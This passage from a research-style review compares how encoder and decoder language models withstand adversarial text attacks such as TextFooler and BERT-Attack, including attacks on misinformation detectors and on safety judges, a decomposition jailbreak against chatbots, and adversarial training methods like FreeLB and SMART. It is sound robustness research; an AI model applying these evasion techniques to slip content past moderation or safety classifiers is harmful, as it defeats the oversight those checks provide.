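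They also did not ask people to judge the results, and some of their examples are poor. GAversary changed a review's "figures from the real-life story to portray themselves" to "numerals from the real-life story to describes themselves". BAE replaced "powerful" with "short" in the same review, which removes praise that the classifier could reasonably have relied on. A2T changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news item, which makes the item factually wrong but doesn't change its topic.

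The one-word attack by Xu and colleagues (2024) had higher success rates against BERT-base on both film reviews and news. Tuck and Verma (2026) report in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* that Charmer, a character-level attack from 2024, achieves high success rates against both BERT and large language models.

Tuck and Verma also used TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug to produce thousands of successful adversarial examples against two newer encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, so these models are still vulnerable. But they discarded failed attempts, so their data cannot give a success rate. Their statement that attacks on leading transformers often succeed more than 90% of the time cites a 2023 paper. None of these experiments covers ModernBERT.

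To detect adversarial texts, the researchers hid individual words in each text and measured how far the average of the final token vectors moved. It moved about 1.9 times as far for adversarial texts as for ordinary ones, even when they chose the hidden words at random. The instability therefore seems to extend beyond the words the attacker changed. Their detector, which combines these movements with word-importance scores, was right about 76% to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset, model and attack.

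### How many successes are genuine?

The main objection to these success rates is that many of the edited texts no longer mean the same thing as the originals, or are not proper English. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found many such cases among TextFooler's successes. In one, the attack changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and its description from "riveting" to "baffling", so a negative label is arguably correct for the edited text.

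When Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, the average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". In half of the examples, an automatic grammar checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original. People shown a mixture of real and edited film reviews told them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

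These ratings may be lower than those from Jin and colleagues because the questions were worded differently. Jin and colleagues asked whether the two texts were similar, and two long reviews that differ in three words are similar even if one of those words changes the verdict. Hauser and colleagues therefore highlighted each changed word and asked about it directly.

Hauser and colleagues' estimate that only about 1 to 4% of successful attacks are valid also depends on how many words an attack changes. If a share $q$ of word swaps is acceptable and the swaps are independent, all the swaps in an attack with $k$ swaps are acceptable with probability $q^k$. For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so the probability is 24% for one swap, 6% for two and about 1% for three. They argue that the true share of valid attacks is probably even lower, because people are less likely to say that the meaning has survived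 when several words change.

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They used human ratings to set minimum similarities of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added the grammar checker. The average ratings for preserved meaning rose to about 4, but the success rate against BERT collapsed:

| | IMDb | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TextFooler** | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
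| **Stricter version** | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

The word-similarity rule accounts for most of the fall in attack success. When Morris and colleagues removed that rule and kept the others, the success rate on Yelp rose from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing the grammar checker raised the rate only to 5.8%, so the attack doesn't depend on bad grammar.

A detail of TextFooler's similarity check also inflates its success rate. After each swap, the attack compares the new sentence with the previous version and not with the original, so a text can drift a long way in small steps. Hauser and colleagues measured what happens when every version has to stay close to the original:

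| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.88, to the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| **0.5** | 0.88, to the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| **0.7** | 0.85, to the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| **0.7** | 0.90, to the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| **0.8** | 0.90, to the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Correcting the comparison removes more than two thirds of the successes on AG News without changing either threshold.

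### The case for taking the attacks seriously

Hauser and colleagues point out that people accepted some word swaps with similarity scores below the limits that Morris and colleagues chose. The low success rates under those limits therefore leave out some valid adversarial examples, although TextFooler's original rates include many invalid ones.

The strict attack still produced clear mistakes. BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" became "films", although the review was still clearly negative. Even with a 5 to 15% success rate, an attacker can reverse a noticeable share of correct labels without changing what the texts say.

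Morris and colleagues replaced TextFooler's step-by-step search with a genetic algorithm. On MR, the attack's success rate rose from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict rules and from 91.1% to 95.0% under the original ones, but the genetic algorithm needed at least 40 times as many queries. These small gains suggest that the rules affect the success rate much more than the search method does.

The results also look worse for BERT when judged by whether people would still give the text its original label. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) found that people gave the correct sentiment label to 88.8% of original texts and 71.9% of adversarial texts from nine attacks. For five of the attacks, people mislabelled more than a quarter of the examples. But they correctly labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's examples, almost as many as the originals. If this figure also held for MR, TextFooler's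 success rate there would fall from 87% to about 74%, which is still high.

Human evaluators in *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also generally rated TextFooler the best of three attacks for fluency, paraphrase quality and consistent sentiment. The evidence that TextFooler changes a text's correct label is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it changes the exact meaning.

Some attackers also don't need natural text. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone distributing an illegal PDF to readers who know it has been altered and don't mind. A spammer may likewise accept clumsy wording as long as the message gets through. The lenient success rates are more informative about these attackers, while the strict ones suit settings where the text must look untouched.

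### Attacks that transfer between models

An attacker without access to a classifier can build a similar one, attack it, and hope that the same texts fool the target. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested this with 63 models in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. Most were older designs: recurrent networks (LSTMs), some of which process text in both directions (BiLSTMs), and convolutional networks (CNNs), which process short runs of words. The other three were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.

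They attacked 1,000 texts per dataset with each model, then showed 500 of the successful adversarial examples to the others. On AG News with PWWS, the examples fooled the following shares of target models:

| Examples made against | LSTM | BiLSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LSTM** | 45% | 39% | 35% | 19% |
| **BiLSTM** | 39% | 42% | 34% | 18% |
| **CNN** | 34% | 33% | 44% | 17% |
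| **BERT family** | 36% | 35% | 35% | 40% |

Examples made against the older networks rarely fooled the BERT family, but those made against one BERT-family model often fooled another. Jin and colleagues similarly found that, on IMDb, BERT correctly labelled 90% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled a CNN.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT models rely on more words than other models do. They replaced each word of a news item about the computer company HP with an "unknown" symbol and recorded how much the correct label's log probability changed. Most models depended mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", while the BERT models relied on a wider range of words. Replacing "Storage" with "depot" barely affected the BERT models but lowered the log probability by 6.38 in one word-based network. This analysis measures each word's effect on the label, not attention weights, and the published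 illustration covers only this text.

If BERT does rely on more words, attacks that change only a few should be less likely to fool it. Suppose a review has log odds of 3, and each replacement reverses the contribution of the word it replaces. If "Nice" contributes all 3, one replacement lowers the log odds to −3. If ten words contribute 0.3 each, it takes six replacements to bring the log odds below zero.

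The TextFooler results fit this explanation. On all five classification datasets, the attack changed a larger share of words to fool BERT than to fool a CNN or an LSTM. On AG News, for instance, it changed 22.0% of the words for BERT, 18.6% for the LSTM and 15.2% for the CNN.

But spreading the evidence across words does not protect BERT from every small edit. Xu and colleagues flipped most labels by replacing a single word, because their attack can choose from the most damaging words in the whole vocabulary. The new word can add strong evidence for the wrong label as well as remove the evidence in the old word.

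### Why these results do not implicate bidirectional attention

Lenient attacks easily flip BERT's predicted labels, but also those of classifiers without self-attention. TextFooler reduced a CNN's accuracy to 2.8% on MR and 1.5% on AG News, lower than BERT's under the same attack on both datasets. The CNN processes at most five words at a time, so this kind of weakness can arise without long-range bidirectional connections.

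The training data partly explains why these attacks succeed. Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler removed from AG News items appeared a median of 736 times in the training set, compared with 18 for the words it inserted. The inserted words were also much more likely to be associated with a wrong label. Any classifier that learns from word frequencies could make the same mistakes.

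Yuan and colleagues tested this more directly by compiling replacement rules based only on how strongly each word was associated with each label in the training data. In MR, for example, "brainy" appeared only in negative reviews, so the rules substitute it for "brilliant" in positive ones. These rules flipped BERT's label for 20% of AG News items and 45% of MR sentences without querying the model. At least some of the successful edits therefore exploit patterns in the data that a model with any attention mask could learn.

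BERT's advantage over the older networks is no evidence for bidirectional attention either, because BERT is also larger, splits words into pieces, and has learned from far more text. Yuan and colleagues found that the way a model splits text had the greatest influence on whether attacks transferred, ahead of its architecture. Their 63 models included no transformer with a causal mask, so they could not separate the mask's effect from those of pretraining and tokenisation. Separating them requires running the same attacks on encoders and decoders that are as similar as possible in other respects.

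## Experiments that compare encoders with decoders

Researchers can look for an effect of bidirectional attention by making the same edits to the input of an encoder and a decoder, then comparing the damage. Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) did this with BERT-base, GPT-2 and T5-base in *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*. At the time, they knew of no other rigorous comparison that covered both encoders and decoders. T5 combines the two designs, using an encoder with bidirectional attention to process the text and a decoder to generate the answer.

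The tasks came from GLUE, a collection of language tests, and include judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing (MRPC and QQP), and how similar two sentences are (STS-B). Neerudu and colleagues made eight kinds of edits. They deleted nouns, verbs, the first word or the last word, swapped words, added irrelevant words, replaced characters with a probability of 10%, and switched the gender of words such as "him". None of these edits depends on the model's response, so the experiment measures sensitivity to noise, which can be low even in a model that is easy to attack.

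If $m_c$ is a model's score on the clean test set and $m_p$ its score on the edited one, then

$$\text{robustness}=1-\frac{m_c-m_p}{m_c}=\frac{m_p}{m_c}$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% has a robustness of 0.9. By this measure, GPT-2 was the most robust overall, followed by T5 and then BERT.

### Does GPT-2's lead hold up?

GPT-2 had a lower clean score than BERT on all nine tasks for which Neerudu and colleagues list one. Because robustness is a ratio, a model can lead on it and still make more mistakes on the edited text. On CoLA with added words, for example, GPT-2's robustness was 0.92 and BERT's 0.85, but multiplying by the clean scores gives 0.38 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for BERT. The same multiplication for the character edits, which were among the most damaging, gives the last two columns here:

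| Task | Clean: BERT | Clean: GPT-2 | Robustness: BERT | Robustness: GPT-2 | Edited: BERT | Edited: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CoLA** | 0.564 | 0.417 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| **SST-2** | 0.935 | 0.913 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| **MRPC** | 0.831 | 0.721 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| **STS-B** | 0.849 | 0.702 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| **QQP** | 0.888 | 0.877 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

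The scores are correlations for CoLA and STS-B and accuracies for the other three.

MRPC has by far the largest gap, but it is probably misleading. A classifier that gives every text the same label has a perfect robustness of 1, because no edit can change its accuracy. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-2 was only about five points better on clean text, at 72%, and fell to 70% after the character edits. BERT fell to 36%, close to the one third that always answering "not a paraphrase" would get. The simplest explanation is that GPT-2 tended to answer "paraphrase" throughout, while BERT stopped recognising paraphrases once the sentences were full of typos. If two thirds of the pairs had been non-paraphrases, the same behaviour would have made BERT look robust and GPT-2 look poor.

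STS-B requires a model to rank sentence pairs by similarity, so a model that gives every pair the same answer gets no credit. BERT matched or beat GPT-2 on this task under all eight edits.

CoLA is also scored with a correlation, and GPT-2 was ahead on seven of the eight edits. However, many of these edits change the correct label. Deleting the verb from a grammatical sentence, for example, usually makes it ungrammatical, but the scoring keeps the original label, so a model that correctly classifies the edited sentence as ungrammatical is marked wrong.

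GPT-2's advantage on QQP is harder to dismiss. BERT and GPT-2 started within about a point of each other, and after the character edits GPT-2 was five points ahead. But T5, which like BERT reads the text with bidirectional attention, had a robustness of 0.94 on the same test, almost the same as GPT-2's. Bidirectional attention is therefore probably not what weakened BERT on misspelled questions. The cause may be the way BERT splits misspelled words into tokens, or it may be a difference in fine-tuning, since Neerudu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 themselves but downloaded BERT models that others had already fine-tuned.

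### Deleting the first or last word

The path calculations suggested that a causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens. Two of the eight edits allow a rough check, because they remove a word at one end of the text:

| Robustness | CoLA | SST-2 | MRPC | STS-B | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT, first word deleted** | 0.48 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| **GPT-2, first word deleted** | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
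| **BERT, last word deleted** | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| **GPT-2, last word deleted** | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Deleting the first word hurt GPT-2 slightly more than BERT on four of the five tasks, as the theory would predict, but the difference was only 0.01 on three of them. On CoLA, the fifth task, it hurt BERT much more. Deleting the last word hurt both models more than deleting the first on CoLA, STS-B and QQP. English sentences often begin with a word like "the" or "how" and end with one that matters more, which seems to outweigh any effect of the mask.

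### Deliberate attacks on BERT and Gemma

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, used adversarial attacks instead of random edits. Their benchmark, BODEGA, covers four tasks that a social media platform might automate: detecting news articles from hyperpartisan sources, sentences that contain propaganda, claims that the supplied evidence refutes, and rumours in Twitter threads. They ran eight attacks, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, on a small BiLSTM classifier trained from scratch, BERT-base, and two versions of Google's decoder Gemma, with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

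BODEGA has no fixed similarity threshold. Each text gets a score

$$\text{BODEGA score}=\text{confusion}\times\text{semantic similarity}\times\text{character similarity}$$

where confusion is 1 if the classifier's decision changes and 0 if it doesn't, and the two similarities lie between 0 and 1. The average over all texts is the attack's score. An attack that changes 80% of decisions with typical similarities of 0.7 and 0.95 scores about 0.53, and a higher score means a more vulnerable classifier.

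In the targeted version of the test, the attacker starts with non-credible texts that the classifier has correctly caught and tries to get them accepted. The most successful attack on each classifier scored:

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hyperpartisan news** | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| **Propaganda** | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| **Fact checking** | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
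| **Rumours** | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

BERT was the hardest to attack on three of the four tasks. On fact checking, the best attack on Gemma 7B scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT, even though Gemma was more accurate on the original texts (F-score of 0.97 versus 0.94). Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer and more accurate models are not safer from attack, and that a smaller model may be the better choice where people have a reason to evade the classifier.

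The evidence that the newer models are *less* safe is weaker. In the untargeted version, where any changed decision counts, BERT was the hardest to attack on only two tasks, and on rumours its lead over Gemma 7B was 0.20 to 0.21. The order also depends on the attack. These are the targeted success rates of three of the attacks, with BERT first, then Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B:

| Task | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
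|---|---|---|---|
| **Hyperpartisan news** | 95, 95, 55% | 85, 89, 40% | 20, 34, 5% |
| **Propaganda** | 79, 85, 78% | 77, 66, 65% | 64, 38, 29% |
| **Fact checking** | 62, 76, 80% | 49, 38, 40% | 27, 8, 3% |
| **Rumours** | 69, 93, 100% | 70, 86, 90% | 56, 35, 31% |

On fact checking, BERT resists BERT-Attack better than either Gemma model, but TextFooler and DeepWordBug flip BERT's labels more often than Gemma's. DeepWordBug's misspellings do more damage to BERT than to the Gemma models on every task except hyperpartisan news, possibly because Gemma has a much larger vocabulary and was trained on far more text, including text with typos. The models' ranking changes with the task and the attack, while their attention masks stay the same, so the results can't be explained by a simple rule that one mask is more fragile than the other.

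Limiting the attacker changes the order again. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, attacked the same four types of classifiers but allowed only 50 queries per text, on the grounds that a platform would block anyone who submitted thousands of versions of a post. Their own method, TREPAT, asks a language model to rephrase parts of the text, breaks each rephrasing into small changes, and tries combinations of them. A simpler variant submits whole rephrasings. The highest BODEGA scores across these two methods and three older ones were:

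| Task | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hyperpartisan news** | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| **Propaganda** | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| **Fact checking** | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Rumours** | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

BERT is now the easiest of the three to attack on fact checking, where it was the hardest when queries were unlimited.

Gemma 2B is also about 18 times the size of BERT-base. Fine-tuning adjusted all of BERT's weights, while the two Gemma models used QLoRA, which saves memory by storing the original weights at lower numerical precision, keeping them fixed, and training only a small set of added weights. The BiLSTM, which also reads in both directions, was usually the easiest to attack, but it had about a million parameters and no pretraining.

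### Encoders and decoders of the same size

Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, removed the difference in size. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models on three datasets, for detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias, with 600 training texts from each. They then attacked each classifier with TextFooler and A2T, using test sets of 1,000 texts. Averaging their results over the datasets and the two attacks gives:

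| Model | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT-base** | encoder | 110M | 74.4% | 46.5% | 39.8% |
| **RoBERTa-base** | encoder | 125M | 76.1% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| **GPT-2** | decoder | 117M | 73.7% | 43.9% | 41.5% |
| **BERT-large** | encoder | 340M | 71.9% | 49.2% | 36.7% |
| **RoBERTa-large** | encoder | 355M | 78.0% | 40.6% | 46.2% |
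| **GPT-2 medium** | decoder | 345M | 74.1% | 40.5% | 43.9% |

Turbal and colleagues call encoders and decoders comparably robust, and these averages support that. At the smaller size, GPT-2's success rate falls between those of BERT and RoBERTa. At the larger size, it is nearly the same as RoBERTa's. BERT and RoBERTa both use bidirectional attention, yet their success rates differ by 5 points at the smaller size and almost 9 at the larger. Some difference in their pretraining seems to matter at least as much as the attention mask.

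The comparison between RoBERTa and GPT-2 is especially useful because both models tokenise text in the same way, and Yuan and colleagues found that tokenisation had the greatest influence on whether attacks transferred. The two models still differ in pretraining data and objective, and probably in their readout.

The results differ by type of bias, which the averages don't show. On gender bias, the attacks succeeded least often against GPT-2 (39.7%, compared with 43.6% for BERT-base and 46.5% for RoBERTa-base). On political bias, the lowest success rate was against RoBERTa-base (34.8%, compared with 45.7% for GPT-2 and 47.0% for BERT-base). With roughly 750 correctly classified texts in a test set, sampling alone gives each success rate a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on only 600 texts probably adds more variation, since a different random start could produce a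 noticeably different classifier.

The experiment mainly tested transfer learning, in which a model first trains on a larger, related dataset. Attacks usually succeeded more often when the models had first trained on 12,000 texts about a different kind of bias. This happened in all of RoBERTa-base's training sequences, 92% of BERT-base's and 83% of GPT-2's. For BERT-base on gender bias, the extra training raised the average success rate from 43.6% to 55.8%. This 12-point increase exceeds the largest gap between an encoder and a decoder of similar size in the table above.

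Turbal and colleagues also tested three larger decoders without transfer learning and found them no more robust. The average attack success rates were 49% for GPT-2 XL, 50% for Phi-2 and 56% for Gemma 2B. As in BODEGA, these models were fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights, so the higher rates could come from the fine-tuning method, the model size or the pretraining.

### A perfect score from seven attacks

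*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports a larger contrast. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 48% to 3%, while attacks on RoBERTa and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, had a 0% success rate.

These percentages come from small samples. BERT correctly labelled 48 of 100 film-review snippets as positive or negative, about the same as guessing, and TextFooler flipped 45 of the 48. RoBERTa correctly labelled seven of 20 texts, and BERT-Attack failed on all seven. An attack that works 35% of the time would still fail seven times in a row in about 5% of such tests. RoBERTa's clean accuracy is also inconsistent, at 35% in one table and 20% in another.

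Such low accuracies suggest that the models had little or no training for the task. A classification head with random weights can give nearly every text the same label. Edits then won't change the label, and the attack's success rate will be 0% even though the model isn't robust in any useful sense. Flan-T5 also started at 35% accuracy.

The models were also tested differently. RoBERTa was attacked only with BERT-Attack, and Flan-T5 only with TextFooler. According to the description of the experiment, BERT was tested on sentiment classification and RoBERTa on question answering. Even a reliable difference between BERT and RoBERTa would not show the effect of a causal mask, since neither model has one.

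### Encoders and decoders as safety judges

Companies that run chatbots still have a practical reason to compare encoders with decoders, because they need a fast way to check replies for harmful content. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained two encoders from the Ettin family, with 150 and 400 million parameters, for this task. They compared these encoders with decoder-based judges, including LlamaGuard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta, and several large language models prompted to act as judges.

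The smaller encoder missed 42% of harmful cases, the larger one missed 15%, and LlamaGuard 4 missed 66%. But the larger encoder raised many false alarms, so its F1 score, which balances the two kinds of error, was 0.45, compared with 0.55 for the smaller encoder and 0.39 for LlamaGuard 4. The best judge, a large language model following the AILuminate safety benchmark, scored 0.77. The encoders' main advantage was speed. The smaller one processed about 245 conversations per second, while LlamaGuard 4 processed 1.3 on the same hardware.

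The adversarial prompts in this experiment were aimed at the chatbots that wrote the replies, so the experiment tested the judges' accuracy and not their robustness. In a decomposition attack, for instance, the attacker splits a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and asks the chatbot to combine the answers. The encoders saw only the final exchange, and the smaller one missed 51% of harmful cases of this type because it lacked the earlier context. Testing robustness would require taking a harmful reply that a judge had caught and editing its wording until the judge accepted it.

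Jeon and colleagues argue that encoders are well suited to this work because bidirectional attention lets them use the whole text at once. Their results cannot confirm this explanation, since the encoders and decoders also differed in size and training.

### What else differs between the models

The table lists the differences other than the attention mask that could affect each comparison. For studies that used standard software, I assume the readouts were the usual classification heads.

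| | Neerudu and colleagues | Przybyła and colleagues (BODEGA) | Turbal and colleagues | Gidatkar and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | BERT and GPT-2 similar, T5 larger | BERT-base against 2 and 7 billion | matched for BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller GPT-2 models | 110 to 250 million | 150 and 400 million against 2 billion and more |
| **Pretraining data** | different | different | different | different | different |
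| **Pretraining objective** | different | different | different | same for BERT and RoBERTa | different |
| **Tokeniser** | different | different | same for RoBERTa and GPT-2 | different | different |
| **Readout** | probably different | different | probably different | different for Flan-T5 | label from a head against a written verdict |
| **Fine-tuning** | BERT downloaded, others tuned for the study | full for BERT, QLoRA for Gemma | same method at matched sizes | apparently little or none | different |
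| **Clean accuracy** | GPT-2 lower on every task | usually slightly higher for Gemma | similar | 20 to 48% | the quantity under test |
| **Type of attack** | random edits | eight attacks | TextFooler and A2T | not the same for every model | none on the judges |

The models in the 50-query experiment differ from each other in the same ways as those in BODEGA. Of these comparisons, the one between RoBERTa and GPT-2 at matched sizes has the fewest confounds, and it shows no consistent advantage for either model. This could mean that the attention mask has no effect on robustness, or that bidirectional attention makes encoders more fragile but RoBERTa's pretraining compensates for it.

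### A cleaner test

Comparing the paired Ettin models that Weller and colleagues built would remove differences in size, data and training recipe. An experimenter could fine-tune both members of a pair on the same labelled texts with several random seeds, then attack each resulting classifier separately with the same rules and number of queries. The attacks should include both word and character edits, since BODEGA shows that the choice between them can reverse the models' ranking.

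The experimenter could use the mean as the readout for both models, then repeat the test with each model's usual readout. It would also help to compare attack success rates only on texts that both models label correctly, and to record the log odds before the attack, to avoid mistaking a more accurate or more confident model for a more robust one.

The test needs many texts. If attacks succeed about 45% of the time, the difference between two models' success rates has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points with 750 texts per model, so a true gap of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 3,000 texts per model, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points.

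Even a clear gap within an Ettin pair could come from either the mask or the pretraining objective. To separate them, the experimenter could fine-tune each model both with and without the causal mask. Suppose the attack success rates were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with bidirectional attention | Fine-tuned with a causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| **Masked words** | 50% | 47% |
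| **Next word** | 42% | 39% |

The ordinary encoder (top left) and the ordinary decoder (bottom right) are 11 points apart. Changing the mask accounts for 3 of those points and changing the pretraining for 8, so most of the encoder's extra fragility would come from its pretraining. Real results might not add up so neatly, because the other two models would use a mask they weren't pretrained with, and this mismatch could itself make them easier to attack.

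An experimenter could avoid the mismatch by pretraining two new models on masked-word prediction, one with the causal mask and one without, and keeping each model's mask setting the same in fine-tuning. Masked-word prediction, unlike next-word prediction, works with or without the causal mask. With the mask, the model fills each blank using only the words before it. The two models would differ only in the mask, but the one with the causal mask would probably be less accurate on ordinary text, which makes the checks on accuracy and confidence more important.

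Earlier studies have carried out parts of this design. Castin and colleagues put a causal mask on a pretrained BERT, but they measured how much single layers amplify small changes in their input and did not attack a classifier. Jeon and colleagues used the Ettin encoders without their paired decoders. Other researchers have adversarially trained Pythia and Qwen classifiers, all of which are decoders. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues came closest to the mask-switching experiment when they fine-tuned both masked-word and next-word models with bidirectional attention, but they compared accuracy on ordinary text. Running TextFooler on classifiers built this way would fill in the left-hand column of the table and show whether the pretraining objective affects robustness when the mask is the same.

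## Adversarial training: the methods and their measured gains

Most of the classifiers in these comparisons were trained only on ordinary text, so their training did not penalize changing an answer after a small edit. Developers try to correct this with adversarial training, in which they change the training texts to raise the classifier's loss, keep the original labels, and train on the changed versions. Some methods shift the embedding vectors slightly, some replace words, and some search the space between a word and its synonyms.

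Developers use adversarial training both to make models more robust and to improve their accuracy on ordinary text. Some of the best-known methods for BERT-style models aimed mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and a method can do this without making a model much more robust.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training texts as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss as small as possible. In the version that Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, start from, the objective is

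$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $(x,y)$ is a text and its correct label, drawn from the training data $\mathcal D$. The table $X$ contains the embedding vectors for the text's tokens, and $\delta$ is the shift, a table of the same shape, so $f_\theta(X+\delta)$ is the classifier's prediction after the shift. The loss $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over the training data.

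The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the most harmful shift of the original embeddings with length at most $\epsilon$. The outer minimum represents the developer, who adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. The limit applies to the text as a whole, so the attacker can use the entire shift on one word or divide it among all of them.

### Training on shifted embeddings

No formula gives the most harmful shift, so the standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), approaches it in small steps:

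$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t+\eta\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right)$$

The gradient $g_t$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ leaves a shift unchanged if it lies inside the ball and otherwise shortens it to length $\epsilon$.

In an invented example of these steps, a text has one token with the embedding $(1,0)$, and the classifier's log odds for the correct label are 3 times the first number plus 4 times the second. The radius is 0.5 and the step size is 0.4.

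| | Shift | Length | Log odds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | (0, 0) | 0 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| **After the first step** | (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| **After the second step, before projection** | (−0.48, −0.64) | 0.8 | −1.0 | 1.31 |
| **After projection** | (−0.30, −0.40) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

The second step would have flipped the label, but it leaves the ball, so the projection brings it back to a point where the label is still correct. The developer then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at this point and updates them. The input gradient points the same way at every step in this example, but in a transformer it changes as the embeddings move, so PGD has to recompute it each time.

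This makes PGD expensive. Each step requires a full pass forwards and backwards through the model, and the weight update requires another. FreeLB makes better use of these passes. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also supply the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. PGD ignores the weight gradients from the intermediate steps, and FreeLB keeps them:

1. Start from a small random shift.
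2. Run the model on the shifted embeddings and compute both gradients.
3. Add the weight gradient, divided by the number of steps $K$, to a running total.
4. Move the embeddings in the harmful direction and project back into the ball.
5. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the weights once with the total.

The model learns from $K$ shifted versions of each text, from mild to more harmful, as if the training batch were $K$ times larger.

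Fine-tuning often uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. If the dropout pattern changed at every step, each step would attack a slightly different network, so Zhu and colleagues keep the same pattern for all $K$ steps. This raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.1% on RTE, a small dataset for judging whether one text follows from another.

### Penalising changed predictions

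Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, also search for a harmful shift in embedding space, but they measure harm differently. Their training loss for one text is

$$\ell\bigl(f_\theta(X),y\bigr)+\lambda\max_{\|\tilde X-X\|\le\epsilon}D\bigl(f_\theta(\tilde X),f_\theta(X)\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unchanged text. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, compares the predictions for the shifted embeddings $\tilde X$ and the original ones, without using the correct label $y$. For classification, $D$ is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. With two labels, it equals the change in probability multiplied by the change in log odds.

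Two invented cases show the difference:

| Probability of the correct label | Loss on the shifted text, as in FreeLB | Penalty in SMART |
|---|---|---|
| **0.55 before the shift, 0.55 after** | 0.60 | 0 |
| **0.95 before the shift, 0.80 after** | 0.22 | 0.23 |

FreeLB gives more weight to a text the classifier is unsure of, even if shifting the text's embeddings doesn't change the output. SMART's penalty is zero for such a text and applies only when the shift changes the output. SMART therefore constrains the local Lipschitz constant more directly than FreeLB does, while the ordinary loss trains the classifier for accuracy.

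SMART shifts each number in an embedding by at most 0.00001, and Jiang and colleagues take a single step to find the harmful direction. SMART's second component penalises large changes in the model's predictions from one weight update to the next, which stabilises fine-tuning and involves no attack.

### Gains in ordinary accuracy

In image recognition, adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unchanged images. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10% on one dataset and 15% on another. With language models, researchers had instead seen accuracy improve, and Zhu and colleagues say they focus on the effect on ordinary accuracy rather than on the security benefits.

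The results from 2019 bear this out. These are scores on unedited text, as Jiang and colleagues report them:

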